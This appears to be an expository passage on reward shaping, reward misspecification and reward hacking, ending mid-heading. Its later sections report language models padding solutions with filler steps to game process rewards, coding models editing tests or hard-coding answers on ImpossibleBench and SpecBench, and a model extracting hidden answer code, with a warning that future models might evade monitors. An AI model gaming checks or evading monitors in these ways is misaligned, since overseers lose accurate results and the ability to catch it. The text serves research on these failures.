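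The theorem allows any potential, but some are more useful than others. If Φ(s) is minus the optimal cost from s, the shaped optimal cost is zero everywhere, and the learner can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Designers don't know that function in advance, so they approximate it. For a grid where an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8, Ng and colleagues used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and potentials of this kind cut learning time substantially. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that a learner with these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but takes its initial Q-values from the potential, so the potential is in effect a first guess that experience corrects.

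### Where the guarantee stops

By the theorem, adding a potential doesn't change which policy is optimal under the designer's original cost, even if that cost is wrong. If she set the collision cost at 500 when it should have been 2,000, the short route stays optimal whatever potential she adds.

Episodes that end need more care because the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, where entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100. The first state has a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are therefore 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, and the learner chooses the worthless first state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

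The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the bonus on the last transition instead, but then the potentials of the states just before the end cause the same problem. With a final potential of zero, the last transition cancels all the bonuses the learner has accumulated. On the ten-step delivery, the progress bonuses for the first nine steps come to 9 × 0.99⁹, and the tenth step removes exactly that amount. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. When several learners share an environment, a nonzero final potential can also create a new Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of policies from which no learner gains by changing only its own policy.

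A planner is different because its simulated plans stop at a horizon while the real task continues. The leftover term then acts as a terminal value, lowering the total cost of plans that end in promising states. If the designer set it to zero, shaping would have no effect on the plan. If the planner already has a terminal value, the designer has to adjust it to avoid counting the same prospects twice.

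### Charges and bonuses for time

Adding a constant k to every stage cost does not change which policy is best in a task that never ends. In a task that ends, it adds k times the number of steps to the undiscounted total. If all episodes have the same length, the best policy is still unchanged. Otherwise, a positive k favours short episodes and a negative k favours long ones.

The delivery trip shows both effects if staying parked again means 100 steps of waiting at a cost of 1 each.

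| Constant added to each step | Short route | Long route | Stay parked | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 | 0.2 | 0 | Stay parked |
| 0 | 30 | 20.2 | 100 | Long route |
| +1 | 40 | 40.2 | 200 | Short route |

The collision cost is correct in all three rows. If a designer adds 1 to the per-step cost to make the vehicle finish sooner, it takes the dangerous road. If she subtracts 1 so that ordinary driving has zero cost, the vehicle stays in the depot.

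Time costs are more dangerous still if the learner can end an episode by failing. Suppose that 50 steps remain at a cost of 1 each and that a crash ends the trip. Crashing is optimal if its penalty is less than 50. At γ = 0.99 the remaining steps have a discounted cost of 39.5, so any penalty above 39.5 deters a crash at that point. An earlier crash avoids more steps and needs a larger penalty to deter it, so the incentive to crash is strongest at the start.

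The danger is also greater during training than the optimal values suggest. A penalty of 100 is enough to deter crashing on a 50-step trip, but an untrained vehicle might wander for 500 steps before it finds the customer. For that vehicle, crashing immediately appears to reduce the total penalty from 500 to 100. If it then does so on every trip, it never gets the practice it needs to reach the customer faster.

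Bonuses for survival have the opposite effect. With a bonus of 1 for each step without a crash and γ = 0.99, driving around forever is worth 100. If arriving ends the episode, the vehicle will avoid the customer unless arrival is worth more than 100. Game-playing programs have also exploited endings. A program written by Tom Murphy in 2013 paused Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose. Learners playing Road Runner have got themselves killed near the end of the first level to replay it, because its points were easier to get than those on the next level.

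### Imitation and time limits

A designer can introduce a time bonus without explicitly specifying one. In adversarial imitation learning, a second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from a human demonstrator. The learner's stage cost depends on D, so the learner should come to behave like the demonstrator. When the imitation is perfect, the discriminator cannot distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, and D = 0.5.

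One possible stage cost is −log D, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human took the step. This cost is always positive. A perfect imitation of a ten-step delivery has D = 0.5 at every step, so it costs 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. A crash on the first step might have D = 0.01, but it costs only 4.6 because the episode ends there. Another possible stage cost is log(1 − D), which is always negative and therefore a bonus. The perfect delivery now earns 6.9, while loitering for 100 steps at D = 0.2 earns 22, even though each of those steps is probably not human. This survival bias comes from the sign of the function, and it can make a method look good on tasks where the aim is to stay alive.

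The sum of the two, log(1 − D) − log D, equals zero at D = 0.5, which removes the constant there. A more thorough remedy is to keep scoring after the episode ends, as if it continued in a state called "arrived" or "crashed". The demonstrators' trips all continue in "arrived", so the agent can no longer escape further costs by crashing.

Time limits raise a similar problem. Many training runs stop each episode after a fixed number of steps just so the learner can start again. Suppose the designer cuts off the vehicle's trips after 15 steps, and the learner treats the cut-off as the real end of the task, with no later costs. The short route still costs 30, because its collision risk falls within the limit. The long route and driving in circles now both cost 15, so the learner has no reason to prefer the route that delivers the parcel.

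When the limit is only a convenience, the learner should add its estimate of the remaining cost at the cut-off. The long route then comes to 15 + 5.2 = 20.2 again. A learner that does this can also leave the potential at the cut-off unchanged, because its estimate of the later shaped costs already cancels the leftover term. If the limit is part of the task, for example because the customer leaves after 15 steps, the episode really does end there, and the state must include the time left because the best action depends on it.

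### Scoring each step of a language model's reasoning

Language models now learn to solve mathematical problems by reinforcement learning. The model writes out a solution in steps, and a checker rewards it if the final answer is right. A long solution therefore gets only a single score at the end, the same difficulty that led Randløv and Alstrøm to reward progress. To address this, researchers train a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step as it appears.

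*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents process reward models as a direct application of potential-based shaping, which is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. That description is correct only if the learner receives the change in a potential, such as the share of the solution that is valid so far. If the learner receives a score for every step and adds them up, the scheme is direct shaping, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The guide also rates process rewards as harder to exploit than rewards for the final answer, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may learn to produce steps that sound correct while it becomes less reliable.

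The sign of the score matters here for the same reason as in imitation learning. If the reward for each step is its estimated probability of being correct, every step adds to the total, so longer solutions receive more reward. The textbook gives the logarithm of that probability, which is never positive, as a possible reward. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct then total −0.51, while two steps at 80% total −0.45. Process reward alone therefore favors the shorter solution, even though each of its steps is less likely to be correct.

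Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematical questions. The reward summed positive scores for each step, with a weight of 1 on the step scores and 5 on a correct final answer. The model learned to add steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one solution, five sensible-sounding steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98, and filler such as "Step ready" scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total for that solution was 146. The process reward model gave the filler low scores, but they were still above zero, so each extra step increased the total. At 0.15 per step, 34 filler steps are worth as much as a correct answer.

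They proposed two corrections. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces anything positive with zero, so that good steps earn nothing, bad steps lose something and padding cannot help. Differencing, which they call Delta, gives each step its own score minus the score of the next step. The final step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its whole score. From step k onwards the sum telescopes to

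(score of step k) + (reward for a correct answer)

so that later steps cannot add to the process reward.

Despite the telescoping, this is not potential-based shaping, because the remaining score belongs to the step the model has just chosen and can still influence that choice. It also leaves a slight incentive to continue, since one more filler step earns 0.15 on top of the correctness reward, while a final step earns only the correctness reward. Clipping first removes this incentive by making the filler's score negative.

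| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH test |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer + summed step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer + clipping | 30.30% |
| Correct answer + differencing | 30.68% |
| Correct answer + both | 31.44% |

The 11.16% figure comes from the first of five passes through the data, because performance degraded further after that. Summing undoubtedly hurts performance, but the benefit of the repaired scores is much less certain. The best combination beats the plain reward by 0.86 percentage points, and with 5,000 test questions, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.65 points. When larger models gave their most probable answer, the combination gained a few tenths of a point over the plain reward, and in one case lost 0.42. Gains were more consistent when the researchers sampled the answers at random.

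Gao and colleagues also tested two older remedies on correct solutions padded with nonsense steps, repeated steps or a repeated last sentence. A constant penalty per step still favoured some padded versions, as did dividing the scores by the number of steps. A repeated correct step may score over 0.9, so a constant penalty large enough to outweigh that score would also outweigh the score of almost every necessary step.

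### Scoring by the worst remaining step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replace the sum of step rewards with the minimum. They note that researchers who use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions usually rate each one by its lowest-scoring step, since one mistake is enough to ruin a proof. They argue that training should do the same, so they define the return from step t as the lowest score from t to the end, and steps after the worst one get nothing. In cost terms, the learner minimises the highest remaining stage cost instead of the total.

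In practice they leave the training code alone and reweight the scores. Each score rᵢ is multiplied by

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

which puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score when the temperature T is small. They used T = 0.1. The process reward model learned from PRM800K, a set of solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and the language models trained on about 8,000 problems. In the mixed version, only 800 of these problems had an answer that the checker could use.

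With summed scores, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. Summing had made the model more likely to write introductory "thinking" steps, which scored well, and less likely to write the solution steps, where mistakes occur, so it learned to think about the problem without solving it.

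The same model averaged 49.3 with the worst-step rule and no checked answers, 48.3 with checked answers alone and 53.3 with the mixture. Process rewards also brought it to a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps that checked answers alone needed. The mixture's lead depends heavily on one test, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 and the other two versions scored 60. The three versions' averages on the other four tests are within about a point of each other. But the mixture also led by 2 to 3 points on two other base models.

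These scores come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't show how training ended. With process rewards alone, exploitation returned at about step 270, and the process reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to answer "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't reflect the fact that nothing follows.

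The worst-step rule probably contributes. It scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding steps can never raise the score, and no solution can score higher than its first step. This removes the reward for padding but still encourages the model to stop early, and only the checked answers counteract that. Cheng and colleagues also produced a model that wrote its whole solution as one very long step, but they attribute this to an averaging formula that penalised solutions with many steps.

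The mixture could also fail. In a run with doubled process rewards, training collapsed within five updates after the model produced long, repetitive solutions with correct final answers. The checker approved these solutions, and the process reward model's training data contained nothing like them. When the researchers gave such solutions a reward of zero, the model produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

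### Length penalties and tool calls

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a later survey, accepts that summation is a primary cause of problems with process rewards. It recommends caution with every added term, since each gives the policy something new to exploit. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that more and more systems depend on process reward models, although researchers have studied them much less than models that score whole answers.

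*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to write critiques, with a process reward for how well they matched those of human reviewers. The reward first measured recall, the share of the human points that the model covered, and the model wrote far too many critiques. A measure that also accounted for irrelevant points worked for longer, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the program that compares critiques check for repetition first.

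A model that names the emotions in a video padded its answers too. The scoring rule in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) ignored synonyms, so extra emotion words carried no penalty and improved the odds of a match. The researchers multiplied the score by a length penalty based on the number of emotion words in the answer and in the reference, in three versions of decreasing strictness. Under multiplication, a wrong answer scores zero at any length, so it cannot gain by being short, as it could with a fixed penalty per word, but it also loses nothing by being long. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) identifies a related weakness in methods that withhold the reward from answers over a length limit. These methods do not penalize answers that are too long or wrong, so once a model has passed the limit, further words do not lower its score.

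When a model can call a search engine or run a program, the designer also has to set a cost for each call. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each search has a penalty of 0.1. A search is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. If the true cost of a search is 0.01, the model will answer from memory in many cases where it should have searched. A bonus for searching can encourage the model to search when it doesn't need to. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists a method called proof-of-use, intended to counter "tool-call hacking", in which a research agent makes plausible calls for the reward and ignores what they return.

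## What happens when the optimiser gets stronger

A wrong cost does harm only through policies that the learner can find. Suppose the delivery vehicle's collision cost is set to 500 instead of 2,000, but its navigation program knows only the main roads, and the short route uses a side street. The vehicle takes the long route and has zero regret. Then an update adds the side streets, and the vehicle switches to the short route. The specified cost per trip falls from 20.05 to 15, while the true cost rises from 20.2 to 30. An engineer who looks only at the specified cost would conclude that the update succeeded.

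In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiment on this effect. They trained learners of different strengths on nine deliberately misspecified rewards, then scored the learners on the true rewards.

### Nine wrong rewards in four simulators

In the traffic simulator, the learner controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers, either where a slip road joins a highway or where a highway narrows from four lanes to one. In the epidemic simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the learner decides each day whether to tighten, relax or maintain social distancing. In the diabetes simulator, it sets a patient's insulin dose every five minutes. The fourth simulator is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

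Pan and colleagues deliberately introduced three kinds of error. A wrong weight gives the right quantities the wrong relative importance. A wrong concept uses a different quantity to express the same idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. A wrong scope covers only part of the area or period that matters.

| Simulator | Error in the specified reward | Kind | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
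|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Health cost penalised too little | Weight | No | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
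| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces money cost | Concept | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues varied the learner's strength by changing the number of parameters in its neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, depending on the simulator. With five of the nine rewards, larger networks did worse on the true reward. In four of those cases the drop was abrupt, because beyond a certain size the learner switched to a different way of behaving. The researchers call this a phase transition. One of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four wrong concepts, but nine cases are too few to rank the kinds of error.

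They made learners stronger in three other ways, each in one simulator. In traffic, they rounded every acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the specified reward about the same and lowered the true one. In the epidemic, more random testing gave the learner better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, they trained for longer with a reward that undercounted smooth movement, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. The table lists what appears to be the same reward as harmless, presumably because it records the effect of network size. Testing a reward against one kind of increase in strength may therefore miss harm that another kind causes.

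### The car that never merges

The most striking shift happened on the slip road, where the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let their car join the highway, which slows the traffic a little. Larger networks stop the car on the slip road. Suppose there are twenty cars, nineteen already on the highway. If the merge slows everyone to 25 metres per second, the average speed is 25. If the twentieth car stops and the others continue at 30, the average falls only to 28.5. Stopping therefore earns more reward than merging, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

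In the epidemic simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But they scored badly on the true reward, which also included political cost, because they imposed strict rules while few people were visibly ill.

The diabetes case is more debatable. The specified reward measures the patient's risk of dangerous blood sugar levels, while the true reward is the negative of the expected treatment cost in dollars. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. That may well be a worse treatment for a patient who pays for her own insulin, but a patient with good insurance would probably prefer it, which would make the specified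 reward better for her than the true one.

With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, the specified reward paid the plane for surviving as long as possible while firing as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose together. (Some learners also found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level while the game clock ran on, an excellent way to survive without shooting.)

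### Why correlation gives little warning

A bad reward can still correlate strongly with the true one, so checking the correlation may not catch it. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 simulated runs of each policy, very early in training and again when the specified reward peaked. It was lower for the trained policies but usually still high, even in cases of reward hacking. It was negative only when average speed replaced commuting time on the slip road.

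The delivery vehicle shows how this can happen. With the collision cost set at 500, a trip on the short route has a specified cost of 10 or 510 and a true cost of 10 or 2,010. The specified and true costs are perfectly correlated on each route. But the regret comes from choosing the wrong policy, and these correlations only reflect differences between trips with and without a collision under the same policy.

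Since neither the specified reward nor its correlation with the true reward gives a reliable warning, Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change in behaviour. In their benchmark, Polynomaly, a detector receives one trusted policy, usually a small network with acceptable behaviour, and must classify an unknown policy as acceptable or problematic. The baseline detectors compare the two policies' action probabilities in the states that the unknown policy visits. They measure the difference using either the Jensen–Shannon or the Hellinger distance, and take its average or its range over the run.

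Each figure below is an AUROC score, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip road, wrong weight | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Slip road, wrong scope | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Slip road, wrong concept | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
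| Narrowing highway, wrong weight | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, wrong concept | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector falls below 60% on at least one task, and a designer would not know in advance which detector suits her problem. The scores are also imprecise. The first task has seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, which makes 21 pairs, so each pair changes the score by almost five percentage points. One of the researchers labelled all the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones, which are presumably the hardest to judge. Pan and colleagues add that if designers train a learner to avoid detection, the detector also has to be hard for that learner to fool.

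The main experiment used only simulators, and the researchers wrote its nine rewards to study misspecification, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. They also acknowledge that a larger network is not always more capable. Still, the experiment shows that a reward can look fine with a weak learner and fail with a stronger one, sometimes without a gradual decline in between.

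### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a designer could find an imperfect reward that is safe however the learner improves on it. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy, from π to π′, raises one expected total and lowers the other:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the specified reward covers only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. The specified reward and the owner's true reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the specified reward covers the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another while being worth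 less to the owner.

This protection fails when policies can act randomly. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. It is worth 1.5 to the owner but earns 0.5 on the specified reward. Another policy cleans only the attic, which is worth 1 to the owner and earns 1. The policy that is worse for the owner scores higher on the specified reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the learner may use any stochastic policy, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same expected total, or if both rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.) For any other pair, some change of policy raises one expected total and lowers the other. The proof relies on the expected total being linear in the occupancy measure. If two linear functions are not constant and do not increase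 in exactly the same direction, some direction raises one and lowers the other. If a policy gives every action some probability, a small change to it can move the occupancy measure in that direction.

Restricting the learner to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because both sets still allow such small moves. But with a finite set of policies, there is always a non-trivial unhackable reward that differs from the true one. The designer can find one by gradually changing the true reward and stopping when two policies tie, just before their order would reverse.

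In the delivery trip, with only the three fixed choices, whether the pair is hackable does not determine the regret. With a collision cost of 10,000, the short route has a specified cost of 110, worse than parking at 100, although the short route is truly better. The pair is therefore hackable, but the long route is still the best policy and the regret is zero. With a collision cost of about 1,010, the two routes tie and the pair is unhackable, but a learner that chooses the wrong route has a regret of 9.8.

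Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts complex policies that have high true reward but low specified reward, even though a learner is unlikely to find them. They give the example of a robot that is learning to wash dishes, which probably won't learn to solve climate change. They suggest that later work could ignore small losses or weight each reversal by how likely the learner is to encounter it. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not predict how often hacking will occur.

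### The geometry of Goodhart's law

The true reward earned by Pan and colleagues' Riverraid learner rose before it fell. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it with geometry.

Each policy's occupancy measure is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in space. These points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Expected total reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so a reward defines a direction in this space, and the best policy is the point furthest in that direction. The angle between two rewards measures how much they disagree, and it is zero exactly when they rank all policies identically.

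If the delivery vehicle's choice at the depot is treated as a single decision, the polytope is just a triangle. Its corners are the short route, the long route and the depot, and every other point is a random choice among them. Suppose training starts at the centre, where each choice has a probability of one third, and always moves in the direction that reduces the specified cost fastest. With a collision cost of 500, the path has two straight legs:

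| Point on the path | Specified cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| Centre: one third each | 45.02 | 50.07 |
| Edge: short route 52%, long route 48% | 17.45 | 25.25 |
| Corner: short route 100% | 15 | 30 |

On the first leg, the learner mostly reduces its probability of parking, which both costs penalise heavily. The angle between the two rewards is only 9.5°, and a step straight along the specified reward also improves the true reward whenever that angle is below 90°. At the edge, the probability of parking reaches zero. The learner can then improve only by moving along the edge, which shifts probability from one route to the other, and the two costs favour different routes.

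In a larger problem, the path hits one face of the polytope after another and turns each time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the angle between the path's direction and the specified reward never shrinks and generally grows, so the risk that the true reward will start to fall increases with each turn. The true reward doesn't always fall, however. With a collision cost of 1,500, the path would slide along the edge to the long route, and the true cost would keep falling until it reached 20.2.

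Researchers tested how often stronger optimisation eventually lowers the true reward in generated grid worlds, cliff walks, trees and random decision processes. In each one, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten specified rewards. They then trained policies with less and less randomness. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The drop tended to be larger when the angle between the true and specified rewards was wider, and slightly larger for higher discount factors, while the number of states made no clear difference. Because the rewards were random, the percentage is weak evidence of how often the drop occurs with rewards that people write.

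The geometry also doesn't fully explain the abrupt shifts in Pan and colleagues' experiment. Along a path through a fixed polytope, the true reward can change direction suddenly, but it can't jump. A larger network may add policies that a smaller one can't represent, just as the navigation update added options for the delivery vehicle. The learner can then move to a distant corner without passing through the points in between.

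### Stopping before the drop

Karwowski and colleagues use the same picture to decide when training should stop. The designer supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the specified and the true reward. Training stops when

(gain in specified reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the specified reward)

Distance here means distance between occupancy measures, and the length ignores any part of the reward that affects all policies equally. Below this threshold, the path has turned so far that continuing would lower the return under at least one reward within the angle θ, which might be the true reward.

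In the triangle with the collision cost at 500, the specified reward has a length of 67.4, so the threshold at θ = 9.5° is 11.1. The first leg gains 67.4 per unit of distance, but the slide along the edge would gain 3.6, which is below the threshold. Training therefore stops at the edge, with a true cost of 25.25 instead of 30.

The same rule does harm when the collision cost is 1,500. Ordinary training would then move the policy to the long route and bring the regret to zero. But this move gains only 3.4 per unit, below the threshold of 10.4, so the rule stops it. The vehicle keeps choosing at random between the two routes, with a regret of 4.75.

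In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but on average it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The average loss was lowest in the random decision processes, at least half of which lost almost nothing, and highest in the cliff walks. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method where avoiding a drop matters more than performance. It requires estimates of the occupancy measure, which take a lot of computation in large problems. The guarantee also no longer holds if the designer sets θ too low.

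Readers of the team's blog post, also called *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, doubted that anyone could set θ sensibly. One argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. When the British in India paid for dead snakes, the payments were a reasonable measure of what officials wanted until people began to farm snakes, after which they bore no relation to it. One of the researchers replied that the angle weights all states and actions equally, whereas people judge a reward by the few situations they have seen, so two rewards can seem close but be far apart in angle. This makes the theory consistent with the snake farms, but it also means that a designer who relies on ordinary experience will probably underestimate θ. Another reader predicted that the rule would usually stop too early to be useful, and a third said that training a language model probably looks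 nothing like steady movement through a polytope.

### Stronger language models

Researchers can easily strengthen the optimisation of a language model's answers without further training. The model writes n answers to a question, and the user sees only the one that a reward model scores highest. A larger n means stronger selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the chosen answers' scores from imperfect reward models with those from a "gold" model that stands in for the true reward. As n grows, the gold score can rise and then fall, and in some cases it falls from the start. The effect is stronger when the imperfect model was trained on mislabelled comparisons. The gold model is itself only an estimate of human judgement, so the experiment measures a gap between two models.

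Model size can matter as well. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports on language models trained by reinforcement learning against an imperfect evaluator. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the evaluator's flaws 8% of the time, while base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, did so 45% to 50% of the time. The small model was also poor at predicting what the evaluator would accept, which may explain the difference. But that ability does not determine the rate of exploitation, since an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 predicted the evaluator best of all the tested models yet exploited its flaws less often than the other instruction-tuned models.

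Results from finished coding models are more mixed. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, and told models to follow the instructions. A model could therefore pass only by cheating, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognised them. More capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of one set of tasks drawn from real software projects. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7.

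The type of task, the instructions and the option to ask for help affected cheating at least as much as the model did. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of a set of shorter, self-contained problems. On another version of those problems, stricter instructions reduced its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. Letting it stop and ask for human help on contradictory software tasks reduced the rate from 54% to 9%.

Cheating rates don't simply rise among later models either. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports ImpossibleBench cheating rates, among completed runs, of 88% for Claude Opus 4.7, 60% for its successor Opus 4.8, 30% for Sonnet 5 and 22% for Fable 5. All four rates rose when the models also had notes from earlier, harmless sessions, with Opus 4.8 reaching 95%.

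An impossible task measures only an agent's willingness to cheat, because it leaves no honest way to succeed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) instead used 30 tasks that a sufficiently good programmer could complete, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The coding agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping, while a hidden one used several such operations together. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

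Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps. This need not contradict Pan and colleagues' result, because the gap includes ordinary incompetence as well as exploitation. A weak model may try to build a working database and fail to make its parts fit together, and the benchmark counts that failure in the same way as a deliberate trick. There were deliberate tricks too, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests. A stronger model is better both at exploiting a flawed test and at doing the job properly, so its true score depends on which it does more.

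The gap widened on harder tasks. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Giving the agents more attempts to improve their code did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings it made the worst cases worse.

These benchmarks score models on whole tasks and don't show what stage costs the models were trained with. The same is true of an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol published in June by METR, a research group that tests AI models (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

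| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version of its suite that METR (2026) introduced in January take a person eight hours or more, and excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative tasks. Anyone plotting reward hacking against capability therefore has to decide how to count the hacking before measuring the capability.

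METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. It warned that a future model that visibly cheated far less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade the monitors.

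## Checking and correcting a cost function

A designer can find many errors in a cost function before training by adding up the specified cost of a few possible trips and checking whether the totals rank them as she would. With the delivery vehicle's collision cost at 500, a crash on the short route totals 510 and staying parked totals 100, so the crash correctly ranks as worse. The error appears only when she accounts for the chance of a collision on each route, because the cost function then wrongly ranks the short route ahead of the long one.

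Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied checks like these to published research. They surveyed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to train driving programs and examined ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode, so they had to write to the researchers for details.

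| Check | Sign of trouble | Driving papers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for behaviour instead of outcomes | 13 of 19 |
| Order of preference | A trip that people agree is worse scores higher | 7 of 9 |
| Indifference points | The reward accepts more risk than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained policies behave badly in a way that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases |
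| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until the learner behaved | 8 of 8 |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

Failing any of the first five checks means that the reward has a fault, while the last three only give warnings.

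The shaping terms rewarded habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking or steering straight. One paper penalised having the turn signal on. Such terms can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Bonuses derived from a potential function would have left the best policy unchanged, but none of the closely examined papers with shaping discussed this or any other guarantee. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as shaping is partly subjective, and they excluded two arguable cases from the 13.

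Knox and colleagues' count of missing attributes is also subjective, because it relies on their own list, which includes fuel, vehicle wear, obeying the law and the passengers' experience. Adding a missing attribute can also be difficult. For example, if the reward is proportional to progress, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most passengers would prefer the second. To set the weights, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so officials have already set part of the trade-off between time and injuries.

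### A crash against a parked car

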